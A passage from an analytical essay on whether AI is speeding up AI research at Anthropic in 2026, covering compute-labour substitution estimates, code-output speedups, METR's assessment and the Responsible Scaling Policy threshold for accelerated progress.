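| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, the two are complements, and fixed compute caps research output no matter how many AI systems contribute. A software intelligence explosion would then soon stall.

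In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of chips and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. When they counted all research compute, they got a σ of 2.58. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher if the relative price of compute halved, so compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

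Their other specification assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Under this specification, the estimate of σ was −0.10, effectively zero. The same companies' records therefore support an explosion under one specification and nearly rule it out under the other. The result depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, a question on which Davidson and Josephson also disagreed.

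Davidson also replies that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and that abundant AI labour could design each experiment more carefully and stop failures early. The first reply works only for experiments that can shrink as algorithms improve, not for tests that have to use as many chips as the largest training run. But if the number of chips stopped growing, the largest run would stop growing too, and researchers would no longer need ever larger experiments to keep up with it. That would remove one cause of the compute shortage, though extra labour would still add little if σ is near zero.

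Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests a middle case in which research speed could be roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 (reported in Kwa, 2026). With compute fixed, doubling the efficiency of AI labour then multiplies research speed by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If r measures the return to labour and compute together, it would have to exceed 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. Epoch AI's figure for image recognition would no longer be high enough.

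### Eight times the code

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the result.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation of the index from Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But many curves fit a rise from almost nothing to 26 percent in six months. The remaining tasks could also be harder to hand over than those already handed over, and their share of the work is a poor guide to their share of the progress.

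Code output is a more concrete measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, worked out what this implies for a researcher's total output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and AI doesn't help with anything else, a simple model gives

researcher speedup = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

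Kwa's answer hardly depends on whether coding can replace other kinds of research work. If it can't, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made them more than eight times as fast at coding to produce the observed total. If it can, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same total. Across a wide range of assumptions, the answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

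The weak point is that eight times as much code may not be eight times as valuable. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's speedup falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 after a correction near the middle of that range and an allowance for AI helping more with unimportant code. Researchers may also build things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

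With Greenblatt's exponent, a 2.8-fold speedup of researchers produces a 1.8-fold speedup of overall progress. So Anthropic could truthfully report that overall progress had not doubled even if its researchers were getting nearly three times as much done.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment measured the results of the research as well as the work that went into it. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

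This work produced the estimate that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate's statistical interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR handled the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, though its staff wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

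Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, contribute a good deal to this finding. From the public models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. A forum post, dprkay's Shortform (2026), redraws METR's graph and similarly finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. Whether progress only jumped once or also sped up matters for a forecast, because only a faster rate keeps widening the gap from the old trend.

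METR also gave reasons why its figure might be too high. The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. Naam finds that for ordinary work inside OpenAI, the length of task that models could do with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's time horizon predicts. Much of AI research is messy work of that kind. Tests of public models won't easily resolve this, since Kinniment and colleagues concluded later in November that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

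How much of the acceleration comes from AI is even less certain. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, but the public can see that staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI made them about 20 percent faster when it actually made them about 20 percent slower.

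A figure near 12 is less absurd than it sounds, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubled pace. Better methods are only one source of progress, since training compute also grows. If the two contributed equally before and compute keeps its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

(1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2

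Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so researchers have to work at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises her estimate to around ten times. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her calculation assumes that the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, so its agreement with the Slack polls isn't independent confirmation.

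None of this shows that the feedback sustains itself. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper on that question for METR in July 2026, and in September Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to do so. A doubled pace two months later is compatible with their conclusion, because if AI makes researchers several times as productive, progress speeds up at any value of r, and the speedup can later fade. Kwa also puts the ordinary growth of compute at a factor of three a year, so the hardware wasn't fixed.

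METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would clearly prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against σ being near zero at present levels. But METR's staff changed their minds about the possible bottlenecks several times as they learned new details, and they weren't confident in their final answer.

### Has Anthropic reached its own threshold?

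Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public estimates of the acceleration rose quickly. In April, the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview put the acceleration "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI, and described it as greater in engineering than in research judgement. The card for Opus 5.5, in September, gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

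METR's 1.9 is consistent with that series, and is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

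Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The published numbers don't quite establish it. METR's interval goes down to 1.5, and if progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, the fastest earlier rate would be a harder standard than the one METR used. The attribution to AI matters too:

AI's share of the extra pace = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

On that reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. Whether this meets the threshold depends on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only most of it. Either way, Anthropic is close enough that exactly when it crosses the threshold matters less than how fast the figure is still rising.

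### Warning or record?

A measure based on benchmark scores will show a speedup late, because it takes several new models to distinguish a steeper slope from chance. On Epoch AI's index, a model can be nearly five months ahead of trend and still fall within the prediction interval, so if the pace suddenly doubled, typical new models would take about five months to fall outside it.

Publication adds a further delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that July date. At 1.9 times the old pace, 16 weeks bring as much progress as about seven months did before.

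Kwa raises a different problem with a twofold threshold. With Greenblatt's exponents, research speed doubles only when researchers work about 3.5 times as fast, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90 percent of the coding. The threshold also leaves out compute's contribution. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, progress would be about five times as fast by the time the threshold was reached.

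Measures of the work itself can move earlier. Code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. On 8 July, Kwa used the last figure to suggest that overall research speed could double within the next year or so. Four months later, METR estimated that it had roughly doubled. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Kwa's forecast came closer and used a measure that was public at the time, but one forecast is limited evidence.

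Such measures need better data than Anthropic first supplied. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and to a summary that counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for indicators that would change earlier.

The most direct warning of a software intelligence explosion would be algorithmic efficiency doubling faster each time while the number of chips available for experiments stayed the same. That would show that the feedback was sustaining itself, and a forecaster could estimate r from the ratio between successive doubling times. METR's staff saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, but outsiders can't run this test because Anthropic redacted the data, partly to avoid helping other developers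 go faster. Even with the data, outsiders would get no warning of a single large idea. An AI researcher could find one in a week when every index looked normal, and the first sign would be the next model's scores.
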